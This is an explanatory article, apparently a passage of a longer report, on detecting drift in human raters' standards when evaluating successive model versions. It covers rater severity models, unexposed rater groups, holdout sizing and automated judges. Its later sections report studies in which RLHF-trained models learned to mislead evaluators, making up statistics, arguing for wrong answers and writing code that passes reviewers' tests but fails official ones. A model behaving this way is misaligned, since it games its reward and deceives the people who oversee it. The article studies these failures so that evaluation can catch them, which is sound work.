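The left side is again the log-odds of a score of k rather than the next lower one. Here θₙ is the quality of output n, δᵢ the strictness of criterion i and ρⱼ the severity of rater j. The threshold τⱼₖ shows how hard it is to move rater j from the next lower score to k, which helps identify raters who rarely leave the middle of the scale. If a rater's severity rises by 0.5, the odds of the higher score are multiplied by e^−0.5 = 0.61, so a 50% chance of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores falls to 38%.

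To measure drift, the developer can treat the same rater in January and June as two raters, each with a separate severity ρ. The anchor outputs keep the same quality θ on both dates, so a difference in their scores must be estimated as a change in ρ.

This works only if the ratings overlap, as Linacre's small test illustrated. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish mention three to five ratings per output as an example of replication, but point out that different groups of raters also have to rate some of the same outputs. In a drift study, every group would have to rate some shared anchor outputs on both dates.

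Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had published from its early work on summaries and RLHF. Fifteen raters scored news article summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Agreement between two raters on the same summaries ranged from 0.31 to 0.50 (weighted kappa). Some raters were consistently lenient, and one was harsh and gave middling scores unusually often.

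In the raw averages, a model trained without human feedback scored highest of any model. After the researchers adjusted for differences between raters, two models trained with RLHF scored higher than every other source, including the summaries written by people. The better of the two had received many of its ratings from severe raters.

The new ranking should not carry much weight. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the Rasch model separately to each source because they could not estimate a single model with a term for each source from the data. Separate fits do not in themselves put the sources on a common scale, so a difference between two sources may partly reflect how each fit set its zero point. They call the work a proof of concept. They compared raters rather than dates, so the results do not show whether anyone's standards had changed.

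### Why a taste shift remains

A severity term applies to every output alike, so it can absorb a leniency shift but not a new preference for something that only version 2 does. In this invented example, raters have become 0.5 more lenient and have also come to like version 2's style:

| | Version 1's stored outputs | Version 2's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Change due to leniency | +0.5 | +0.5 |
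| Change due to taste | 0 | +0.4 |
| Apparent quality | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| After correcting for severity | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Raters originally scored the stored outputs at 0.6 and now score them at 1.1, so the model correctly estimates that severity has fallen by 0.5. Subtracting this from version 2's score leaves 1.4. The corrected scores therefore give an improvement of 0.8, but the real improvement is 0.4. Version 2 did not exist before the taste changed, so every rating of it reflects both its quality and the new taste for its style. More ratings would therefore not help.

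Pairwise comparison fails for the same reason, since it cancels out changes in raters' leniency but not changes in their taste. A developer can learn more by dividing the old outputs by features that have become common in version 2, and not only by score. If version 1 sometimes used bullet points, and stored answers with bullet points have gained 5 points while plain ones have gained 2, then raters' preference for bullet points has probably grown by 3 points. The developer has to guess which features matter, and version 1 must have had them at least occasionally. If version 2 has an entirely new style, no stored output can show how raters' opinion of it has changed.

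### How often raters contradict themselves

Before a developer interprets a changed rating as drift, it needs to know how often people change their minds within days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this for chatbot answers. Participants compared an answer that used stored information about them with one that did not. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

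Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 79%, and the true uncertainty is larger because only ten people took part. The pairs differed mainly in how they used personal information, which may be harder to judge than other qualities. Still, a developer who found 65% agreement after six months would have no good reason to suspect drift.

Agreement between a rater's old and new choices is a weak measure of drift. Suppose a rater chooses the longer answer in a pair 80% of the time, deciding independently each time. The probability of making the same choice twice is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the rater's preference for the longer answer then falls to 70%, agreement with their old choices becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so a 10-point drop in the preference lowers agreement by only 6 points.

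The direction of the changes is more informative. If raters repeat 200 comparisons with 68% agreement, they change their choice in 64. If their taste is stable, about 32 of those changes should be from the longer answer to the shorter one and about 32 the other way. If 44 are towards the shorter answer and only 20 towards the longer, the difference of 24 is three times its standard error of √64 = 8, so chance is unlikely to explain it. This test assumes that the developer did not select the comparisons by their original result, because such selection would cause more changes in one direction through regression to the mean.

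High agreement between repeat ratings does not rule out drift. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating items across sessions to find raters who have no stable opinion, but warn that such checks miss people who understand a question differently. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will rate consistently. If months of using a model lead raters to read "helpful" as "brief", a repeat test that begins afterwards will show stable ratings. To detect the change, the developer needs ratings of the same items from before and after it.

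### An automated judge as the fixed instrument

Because human raters' standards change, a developer might prefer to use a fixed language model as the judge. The developer could keep the model's version, instructions and settings the same and have it score the old and new outputs at every evaluation. Unlike human ratings, the model's scores would not shift because of fatigue or growing familiarity with a chatty style. If human ratings of the old outputs rise by 5 points while the model's scores for them stay the same, the raters' standards have probably changed.

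An automated judge stays fixed only if its model, its prompt and the method of extracting labels from its replies all stay the same. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of a prompt or the choice of model could shift automated labels by 12 to 85 percentage points. They also list the extraction method as a source of variation.

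The form of the question can also affect ratings. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave moral dilemmas to ten models in 23 configurations and varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first and how the options were labelled. Every configuration had at least one measurable bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, had a combined bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of this was a preference for the word "no", and the rest was a preference for the option printed last. If a developer changed "Is this answer acceptable?" to "Is this answer unacceptable?" between evaluations, such a model could appear to change its standards. Huang's questions concerned moral choices, so the biases may be smaller when a model judges ordinary answers.

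Developers who use a model through a company's servers also have to trust that the company has not changed it. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) reports that a pinned model, one requested by an exact version name, behaved differently within weeks. In Liu's experiments, a language model answered questions using one of 11 prompting strategies, and GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a standard strategy. Winning strategies became more likely to be used in later rounds. Liu then measured how strongly the strategies learned on one kind of task affected what the system learned on another, on a scale where 0 means no effect and anything above 0.5 counts as strong.

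In May 2026, the average effect over eight runs was 1.18. In June, with the same version name and procedure, it was 0 in all eight runs. Liu says the only plausible explanation is that the company had silently updated the model. That is too confident, because Liu reached the model through a reseller, which might have supplied a different model or handled the requests differently. When Liu repeated the experiment through another service on 27 June, the strong effect returned, averaging 1.25 over five runs with the original learning rule. An effect that vanishes and then returns could just as well come from a technical fault as from an update. The samples are also small, and Liu measured what a system learned from the judge's verdicts, not whether the judge changed its verdict on the same text.

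For a developer, noticing that a judge has changed before using its scores matters more than knowing why it changed. The developer can check for changes with an audit set of stored outputs and the judge's original verdicts on them. The judge re-rates these outputs several times at the start, to measure random variation, and again before each evaluation. If the verdicts have changed by more than that variation, the old and new scores are not comparable. Liu recommends repeating the baseline measurements every month and using judges from at least two model families. According to Liu, a method in a 2026 paper by Li uses anchor outputs to tell whether the judge or the system under test has drifted, and it identified the source correctly in all 240 test cases. Using a judge with downloadable weights on the developer's own machines removes the risk that a provider will silently update it.

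A judge model that never changes also keeps its mistakes. If a developer trained it on ratings of version 1, it reproduces those raters' preferences, including their approval of persuasive errors. If version 2 was trained on the judge's scores, it may have learned to exploit those errors, so a high score from that judge is weak evidence of quality. Developers should therefore check for drift with a judge that wasn't used to train version 2. When people disagree with the judge about version 2, the people may be right, because they have learned to spot a fault the judge misses.

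### What else could have moved the raters

A reliable shift in the scores of old outputs shows that the rating process has changed, but not that the model caused the change. Scorers on educational tests drift without having worked with any model. Besides the two shifts in the licensing test, Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes a study in which essay scorers became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The company's business is scoring tests and it is summarising its own research, but the study is a useful example of drift in a programme with trained scorers and a fixed scoring guide. The cumulative effect of the drift was small, less than one point on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish expect larger problems in AI rating, where companies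 often hire smaller groups of less thoroughly trained people for temporary projects.

Suppose raters now score version 1's outputs 5 points higher than they did a year ago. During that year, they worked with version 2 every day, but the developer also rewrote the instructions, and a third of the raters left. Many of those who stayed began using other companies' models at home, which can also change people's standards, as the Chatbot Arena votes suggest. Any of these changes could account for part of the 5-point increase.

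The developer can narrow the possible causes by re-rating some anchor outputs every week, which shows whether scores jumped when the new instructions arrived or rose gradually over the year. It can also measure the effect of the rewritten instructions by giving current raters the old ones for a random half of the old outputs. But a gradual rise could come from raters' growing familiarity with either version 2 or other developers' models. To separate these two causes, the developer needs people who have not worked with version 2 to score the same outputs today.

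## Evaluators who have not worked with the model

People who have never worked with a model cannot have learned to like its habits that way, so comparing their ratings with those of the developer's regular raters can reveal a shift in taste that re-rating old outputs would miss. The quality of the comparison depends on which people are chosen, though, and "unexposed" can mean several things.

### Four meanings of "unexposed"

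| Contact excluded | Someone who still qualifies | What a comparison with other raters tests |
|---|---|---|
| Producing training labels | A customer who talks to the model every day | Whether the model suits only the people who trained it |
| Using or rating this model | A daily user of another company's chatbot | Whether working with this model changed raters' taste |
| Seeing its suggestions | A rater who has read thousands of its answers with suggestions hidden | How far suggestions move ratings |
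| Using any chatbot | Hardly anyone | Whether chatbots in general have changed people's taste |

The last meaning is the strictest, since someone who has never used a chatbot has had none of the other kinds of contact either. It is also the least practical. Only 2.1% of the people Kirk and colleagues resurveyed in 2025 had never used a language model, so at that rate a developer would have to screen nearly 4,800 people to find 100. Those 100 would probably be unusual in other ways too.

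To measure a taste shift, the developer needs raters who are unexposed in the second sense, and that sense has to cover every version of the model. Someone who has rated version 1 for a year may like its familiar style, which would make version 2 look worse than it is. From here on, "unexposed raters" means people who have neither used nor rated any version.

Engineers who test sound quality face a similar choice between "naive" and expert listeners. Aalto University's *Subjective quality evaluation* defines naive listeners as people with no experience of analytic listening and no related expertise. The International Telecommunication Union, which sets standards for such tests, designed a method for naive listeners to rate speech (ITU, 2014), but its earlier guidance always prefers experts for judging sound quality (ITU, 2003). But an expert listener may never have heard the product under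 test. Similarly, a developer can recruit editors or fact-checkers who are good at judging text and new to the model.

### Comparing the version gaps

Exposed and unexposed raters score outputs from both versions during the same week, under the same instructions and with suggestions hidden. Nobody knows which version wrote an output, and each rater sees the outputs in a random order. The developer then calculates how far each group puts version 2 ahead and subtracts one gap from the other:

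taste shift = (exposed, version 2 − exposed, version 1) − (unexposed, version 2 − unexposed, version 1)

The invented example from earlier gives these averages:

| Raters | Version 1 | Version 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| Unexposed | 50 | 57 | 7 |
| Difference | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The exposed raters are 5 points more generous than the unexposed raters to version 1 and 8 points more generous to version 2. Subtracting the 5 points common to both versions leaves 3 points specific to version 2. If the developer had compared the groups on version 2 alone, it would have wrongly attributed all 8 points to a liking for that version.

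The cancellation works less well near the top of the scale. If version 2's outputs already score around 95, lenient raters have no room to add 5 points, so their gap shrinks and hides part of the taste shift. The result also doesn't show whether the exposed raters have become biased or have learned to notice something that newcomers overlook.

### Why chance should decide who works with the model

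The developer's veteran raters and new recruits are the easiest groups to compare, but they would differ even if the model had changed nobody. For example, if version 2 invents fewer references than version 1 and veterans have been trained to check references, they will see a larger improvement than recruits do because they check more carefully.

Differences of this kind can be large. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which two groups of annotators compared pairs of answers to 209 prompts and marked the first answer as better, the same or worse. Highly educated internal annotators who had been through several rounds of training agreed with an AI's labels on 64% of the pairs, while annotators from the general public agreed on 44%. Education, training and earlier contact with AI could each explain part of the difference, and the test cannot separate their effects.

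Veterans are also the people who stayed. In an invented example, half of all new raters put version 2 ahead by 12 points and the other half by 2, for an average of 7. During the first year, 20% of the first half leave, along with 60% of the second half, who dislike the work more. The average gap among those who remain is

(0.8 × 12 + 0.4 × 2) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 8.7

A comparison with new recruits would then show a taste shift of 1.7 points, although no one has changed their mind.

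To avoid both problems, the developer can hire all the raters at the same time, give them the same screening test and training, and have them rate a first batch of outputs. It then randomly assigns half of them to work with the model for, say, three months, while the other half do similar work without it. Afterwards, both groups judge the two versions. Their ratings of the first batch show whether the people who left had different tastes from those who stayed.

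If the second group spends three months rating another company's model that also writes in bullet points, both groups may come to like bullet points, and comparing them will not show the change. Having the second group rate answers written by people avoids this, but that work is less similar to the first group's.

The developer also has to apply any rule for excluding raters to both groups. The ITU warns in its standard for listening tests that choosing or rejecting listeners by their experience or earlier performance can bias the results, and it asks testers to report their criteria.

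### How many ratings the comparison needs

The taste shift combines four averages, each with its own random error. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each average comes from n independent ratings, each average has a standard error of 20/√n. The standard error of the taste shift is twice that, because the four variances add:

√(4 × 20²/n) = 40/√n

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. For a taste shift of 3 points, this gives

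n = (2.8 × 40 / 3)² ≈ 1,400

The developer therefore needs about 1,400 ratings in each of the four cells, or 5,600 in total. Detecting a 3-point gap between two versions within a single group would take a quarter of that total. Halving the effect to 1.5 points would quadruple the 5,600 to over 22,000.

The assumed standard deviation may be too low. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that ratings of identical content in the PRISM dataset ranged from one end of the scale to the other, and suggests that people may have no real preference about greetings and routine factual answers. If the standard deviation is 30, each cell needs about 3,100 ratings. Fewer ratings would be needed if the study left out prompts that nobody has an opinion about. Giving both groups the same outputs would also reduce the number, because differences in quality between outputs would cancel. If those differences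 account for half of the variance, 700 ratings per cell are enough.

The calculation also assumes that every rating is independent, which is wrong when a few people supply many ratings each. Someone who dislikes version 2's style will mark it down every time. Suppose that individual raters' gaps vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 5 points. With R raters in each group, each scoring m outputs from each version, the standard error becomes

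√(2 × (5² + 2 × 20²/m) / R)

Every row of this table has 1,400 ratings in each cell:

| Raters in each group | Outputs per version for each rater | Smallest shift detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 5.3 points |
| 70 | 20 | 3.8 points |
| 280 | 5 | 3.2 points |
| 1,400 | 1 | 3.0 points |

With 20 people in each group, the developer could not reliably detect a shift smaller than 4.4 points, no matter how many ratings each person gave. If each person rates 20 outputs from each version, the developer needs about 115 people per group to detect a 3-point shift. Finding that many people who have never used a popular model may be harder than paying for the ratings.

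Pairwise comparison requires somewhat less reading. In the earlier example, unexposed raters chose version 2 in 67 of 100 comparisons, and 3 points of taste raised the figure to 73. Detecting this difference takes about 830 independent comparisons in each group. Each comparison involves two outputs, so raters would read about 3,300 outputs in total instead of 5,600.

### Held-out labelers at OpenAI

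Researchers at OpenAI recognised early that a model's own trainers are poor judges of it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a small language model to summarise articles, using 60,000 comparisons from labelers at Scale AI. During training, the researchers kept collecting comparisons of the model's latest summaries and retrained the reward model 19 times after the first round. Scale's labelers then judged the final model.

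Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers whose feedback had trained it. High ratings showed that the model had learned what these labelers rewarded, but their judgements might not capture what mattered, and training gave the model an incentive to exploit quirks in how they worked. The summaries suggest that it did. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, yet labelers preferred its summaries to ones written by people. Some labelers may have treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. As a partial remedy, the researchers printed samples so that readers could judge the quality.

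Other people might well have judged differently. When choosing the best of four summaries, Scale's labelers agreed with the researchers 46% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and random guessing would produce 25% agreement.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained the InstructGPT models on demonstrations and rankings from about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They also hired held-out labelers from the same vendors. These labelers took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labelers, and preferred the InstructGPT models to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did.

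In a second test, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group they had not seen, and 72.4% of those made by the groups they were trained on.

The researchers concluded from this only that their models were not simply overfitting to the training labelers. The second test could not have detected drift, because all five groups had worked on the same project. If the models had led every labeler to prefer long lists, a reward model trained on four groups would have learned that preference and predicted it correctly in the fifth.

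The held-out labelers come closer to a test of drift. If months of labelling had given the training labelers a strong taste for InstructGPT's style, the held-out labelers should have preferred it less often. They did not, which is weak evidence against a large shift in taste. But a difference in screening could have hidden such a shift, and "held-out" meant only that these people had supplied no training data. Ouyang and colleagues also tested both groups once rather than across successive versions of the model. The training labelers had limited contact with the kind of model they were judging, because most of the comparison data came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

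According to Coyne, Anthropic chose workers for its 2022 work on RLHF mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and, apart from banning a few whose data were very poor, did not filter them by agreement. The same year, DeepMind asked its annotators whether answers broke specific rules, such as a ban on financial advice. Such narrow questions leave less room for taste, but neither practice excludes people who have worked with earlier versions of the model.

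More recent studies have used evaluators who were new to the task but not randomly sampled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) used 45 teachers, writers, editors and students, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, to judge answers to questions without being told which model had written the argument. The researchers removed evaluators with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the model. This leaves a group that is harder to fool than most raters, but being new to a model still does not protect evaluators from its persuasive errors.

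### How many people to hold back

Raters whom a developer keeps away from the model can't help train it. Medical researchers have studied a similar trade-off with risk scores, which estimate a patient's chance of illness. Doctors treat patients with high scores, which prevents some of the illness. If the developer then retrains the score on those patients' outcomes, the new score will underestimate the risk to untreated patients.

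*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, repeated retraining could settle at a score of 30%. That score prompts mild treatment, which brings the patient's risk to 30%. The prediction is performatively stable, but it hides how much treatment the patient needs.

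One solution is a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat them according to ordinary good practice, and the developer trains the next score on these patients' outcomes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare this with three other strategies and with an idealised "oracle", which learns how patients would have fared without a score but doesn't withhold the score from anyone.

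| Strategy | Data for the next score | Growth of cost with the number of patients, N |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout set | Patients without a score | N^(2/3) at best |
| No update | None, the old score stays in use | At least N |
| Naive update | Patients whose doctors saw the score | At least N |
| Any alternative that stays slightly biased | Unspecified | At least N |

If the harm from having a poor score or none grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients, then eight times as many patients bring four times the harm. Under the other strategies, they bring at least eight times the harm.

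The exponent comes from balancing three kinds of harm. Suppose the developer holds out N^a patients at each update and makes N^b updates per period. Withholding scores then causes harm of about N^(a+b). Training on a small group causes harm of N^(1−a), because the error is inversely proportional to the group's size and affects everyone else. Changes in the population between updates cause harm of N^(1−b). The largest of these terms determines how fast the total grows, and it is smallest when all three are equal, at a = b = 1/3. If the developer cannot update more often as N grows, the total harm grows in proportion to N even with the holdout strategy, but it approaches the oracle's total when the holdout set grows as √N.

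The theory assumes that patients' risks change gradually and that harm is proportional to the score's squared error. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that the advantage still holds under somewhat weaker assumptions.

They apply the method to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. With 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, N is 400,000. Two ways of estimating the best holdout size give 10,271 and 13,313 women, both about 3% of the total. The expected number of cases over five years is almost the same for both, at 8,172 and 8,164.

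These sizes are illustrative. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues did not have the original patient data and used synthetic data instead. They also say that aspirin lowers the risk to 63% of its untreated level, but under their formulas it falls to 37%.

#### A single round

A simpler case shows where a square root comes from. Suppose that a developer has N raters and keeps n of them away from the model, each at a cost of k in lost work. The other N − n raters supply the training data, which the developer corrects for drift using the judgements of the n unexposed raters. The fewer unexposed raters there are, the less accurate the correction is, so let the error cost c/n for each exposed rater. The total cost is

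kn + c(N − n)/n = kn + cN/n − c

Its slope is k − cN/n². Setting this to zero gives n = √(cN/k). With N = 10,000, c = 25 and k = 1, the developer should hold back √250,000 = 500 people.

| Raters held back | Lost work | Cost of error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2,475 | 2,575 |
| 300 | 300 | 808 | 1,108 |
| 500 | 500 | 475 | 975 |
| 700 | 700 | 332 | 1,032 |
| 900 | 900 | 253 | 1,153 |

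Holding back 400 people too many raises the total by 178, while holding back 400 too few raises it by 1,600. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also advise choosing a size on the large side. If the pool has four times as many raters, the best number to hold back only doubles, from 500 to 1,000, and so falls from 5% of the pool to 2.5%. Choosing c is the hard part, since few developers will know how much harm a given error in their drift estimate does.

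Raters are only analogous to patients in a holdout set. A patient in the holdout set has an outcome whether or not anyone studies it, and recording the outcome does not give the patient a score. A rater has to read the model's answers to judge them, so each evaluation gives the rater some exposure to the model. The 500 people are enough for one evaluation, but ten evaluations with new people each time would use half of the 10,000.

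One medical problem does apply to raters. The theory assumes that patients without a score receive the care they would have had if the score did not exist, but doctors who see many scores may learn which kinds of patients score as high-risk and treat the holdout patients accordingly. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest giving each doctor only scored patients or only unscored ones. Unexposed raters could similarly pick up the exposed raters' standards from a shared chat channel or from an experienced reviewer who corrects their work, so they need their own channel and reviewers who have not worked with the model.

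### Rotating people through the unexposed group

Raters are no longer unexposed once they have worked with the model, so a developer that releases versions regularly needs a steady supply of new raters. It can hire and screen several groups at once, randomly assign when each group starts on the model, and give them other work until then.

| Group | Version 2 release | Version 3 release | Version 4 release |
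|---|---|---|---|
| A (has worked with version 1) | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| B | Unexposed, then joins regular raters | Exposed | Exposed |
| C | Other work | Unexposed, then joins regular raters | Exposed |
| D | Other work | Other work | Unexposed, then joins regular raters |

At each release, the newest group and the regular raters judge both the new version and the previous one. The new group then joins the regular raters, so nobody's unexposed judgement is wasted. With 115 people in each group and four releases a year, the developer would need 460 new raters annually, plus replacements for people who leave while they wait.

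The schedule also shows how a taste develops. By the release of version 4, group A has worked with the model for three periods, B for two, C for one and D not at all. If their gaps in favour of version 4 are 10, 9, 8 and 7 points respectively, the taste probably grows with experience. If the gap is 10 points in A, B and C but 7 in D, raters may acquire the taste quickly and then stop changing. Other companies' models may have changed everyone's taste in the meantime, but start times were assigned at random, so this should affect all four groups about equally and cancel out when they are compared.

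Reusing evaluators would be cheaper. A developer can check how quickly their taste changes by comparing the gap on the first ten outputs from each version with the gap on the last ten. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people took on much of a network's bias within 300 trials, so a session of 40 outputs may influence them less. Even if the gap stays steady, someone who judged version 2 in March has already seen its style when they compare it with version 3 in June. A few months' rest might restore their old taste, but a developer would have to test this before relying on it.

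### Raters who secretly use chatbots

A rater who qualifies as unexposed when hired can still ask a chatbot to do the rating. If that chatbot is the model under test, the rater has then both used the model and seen its suggestions, and the developer has no record of either. Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions alone can move people's labels a long way towards a model's.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI in rating work. IBTimes Australia's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, adds that some projects may involve more than 10,000 contractors and that one worker said colleagues used AI "all the time". This evidence comes from a handful of anonymous workers and some internal documents, so it does not show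 how common the practice is.

Estimates of how many online workers use language models vary widely. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used one to summarise a text. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reported surveys with 250 participants in total and found rates from under 10% on the research platform Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

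The largest study is more reassuring about Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 of their submissions and found that a small number of workers accounted for much of the AI use. But researchers routinely approved the affected submissions, so approval is not evidence that a person did the work. ChatGPT histories also don't show help from other chatbots, and people who donate their histories may have less to hide.

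Most of this research concerns written answers. Someone who only has to click on a score saves little time by asking a chatbot, unless the text being scored is long or needs checking.

The damage depends on which group the secret users are in. In the invented example, let a chatbot put version 2 ahead by 15 points, and let 20% of some groups copy its scores:

| Who copies the chatbot | Exposed gap | Unexposed gap | Estimated taste shift |
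|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 20% of unexposed raters | 10 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 20% of both groups | 11 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| 20% of exposed raters | 11 | 7 | 4 |

The last row may be the most realistic if working with a model also makes people rely on chatbots more. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found that workers who often used language models were considerably more likely to use one for the task.

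Asking raters not to use a language model helps somewhat. In an experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, 720 Prolific workers summarised medical abstracts. Estimated model use was 27.6% when the researchers did nothing to prevent it, and 15.9% when they explicitly asked workers not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image that couldn't be copied. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers whose summaries showed clear signs of AI use admitted it. The researchers also warn that blocking copy and paste removes one of the best clues that a worker used a model. Showing text as an image is probably a weaker obstacle now, because chatbots have become much better at reading images since 2023.

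Writing style can't reveal AI use when a rater submits only a number. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed AI use. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. Only speed applies to a score, and a fast rater may be careless rather than using AI. One contractor told 404 Media, the outlet that published Cox's report, that they sometimes chose answers at random or picked the worst on purpose.

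Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a check that needs no text. The developer asks a chatbot to rate the same outputs as the raters. Among outputs that the chatbot rated the same, such as "good", the developer measures how often two raters agree about the same output, then subtracts how often one rater's verdict on one output matches the other's verdict on a different one. Honest raters notice differences that the chatbot missed, so they agree more often when they are judging the same output.

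For example, suppose the chatbot calls a set of outputs good. Honest raters call half of them good 90% of the time and the other half good 30% of the time. Two honest raters agree 70% of the time when they rate the same output and 52% of the time when they rate different ones, so they score 0.18, the difference between the two rates. A rater who copies the chatbot always says "good" and agrees with an honest rater 60% of the time in both cases, so they score 0.

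In tests that simulated cheating on two real sets of subjective labels, the method was more robust than the alternatives. It works against people who copy the chatbot or answer at random, but it is less reliable against people who form an opinion first and then mix in the chatbot's answer, and against people who use a chatbot other than the one the developer checks.

This check has a further problem in a study of drift. Raters who have honestly come to share the model's taste may add little information beyond the model's own answers, so they could also get low scores. If the developer excluded them as cheats, it would underestimate the taste shift by removing people whose judgement the model had changed. It is safer to exclude raters based on evidence of what they did than on how they rated. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews from *New Scientist*,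 describes software that takes screenshots of AI trainers' screens at random moments and has caught some with a chatbot open in another tab. The software would miss a chatbot used on a phone. With only 115 unexposed raters judging 40 outputs each, the developer could afford to have them work in a supervised room.

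## Comparison sets with answers fixed in advance

Unexposed evaluators can still approve persuasive errors. If version 2's invented references are more plausible than version 1's, newcomers and veteran raters may both score version 2 higher, and comparing the two groups would show no taste shift. To catch such errors, a developer needs a way to check outputs that doesn't depend on whether they look right to people. A gold set provides one because its answers are fixed in advance.

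### Wrong answers that convince newcomers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

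The researchers first trained each model on examples and then applied RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate human judges, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

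The 35 evaluators who had passed the screening had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The models were made only for this study, so the evaluators had no earlier experience with them. All of them judged blind, and nobody saw the same question twice.

| Task | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | Mistaken verdicts, before and after RLHF |
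|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose every time, but correctness barely changed. With the general reward model it went from about 52% to about 50%, according to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

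The evaluators used the full three minutes on answers to the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so they had not become careless. Their comments suggest that the trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up better evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program for the same problem.

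Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, this training improved the model's choices without making its arguments more convincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. A developer who relied on ratings could therefore have rejected the better model.

### Flaws in the training

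Chandna and colleagues found serious problems in how the researchers had trained the reading models. The training code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models received none of the passage. Neither the model nor its judge had the text needed to identify the right answer, so training could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded. The code also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

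Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost improvement in accuracy, but the original result may also have depended on the older model. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real judges cannot check long texts either.

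The study is poor evidence of how far ordinary RLHF makes errors more persuasive. Its evidence about people is stronger, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and their objections concern how the models became persuasive. Evaluators who had no stake in the models and could consult the passage still approved about two thirds of the wrong answers.

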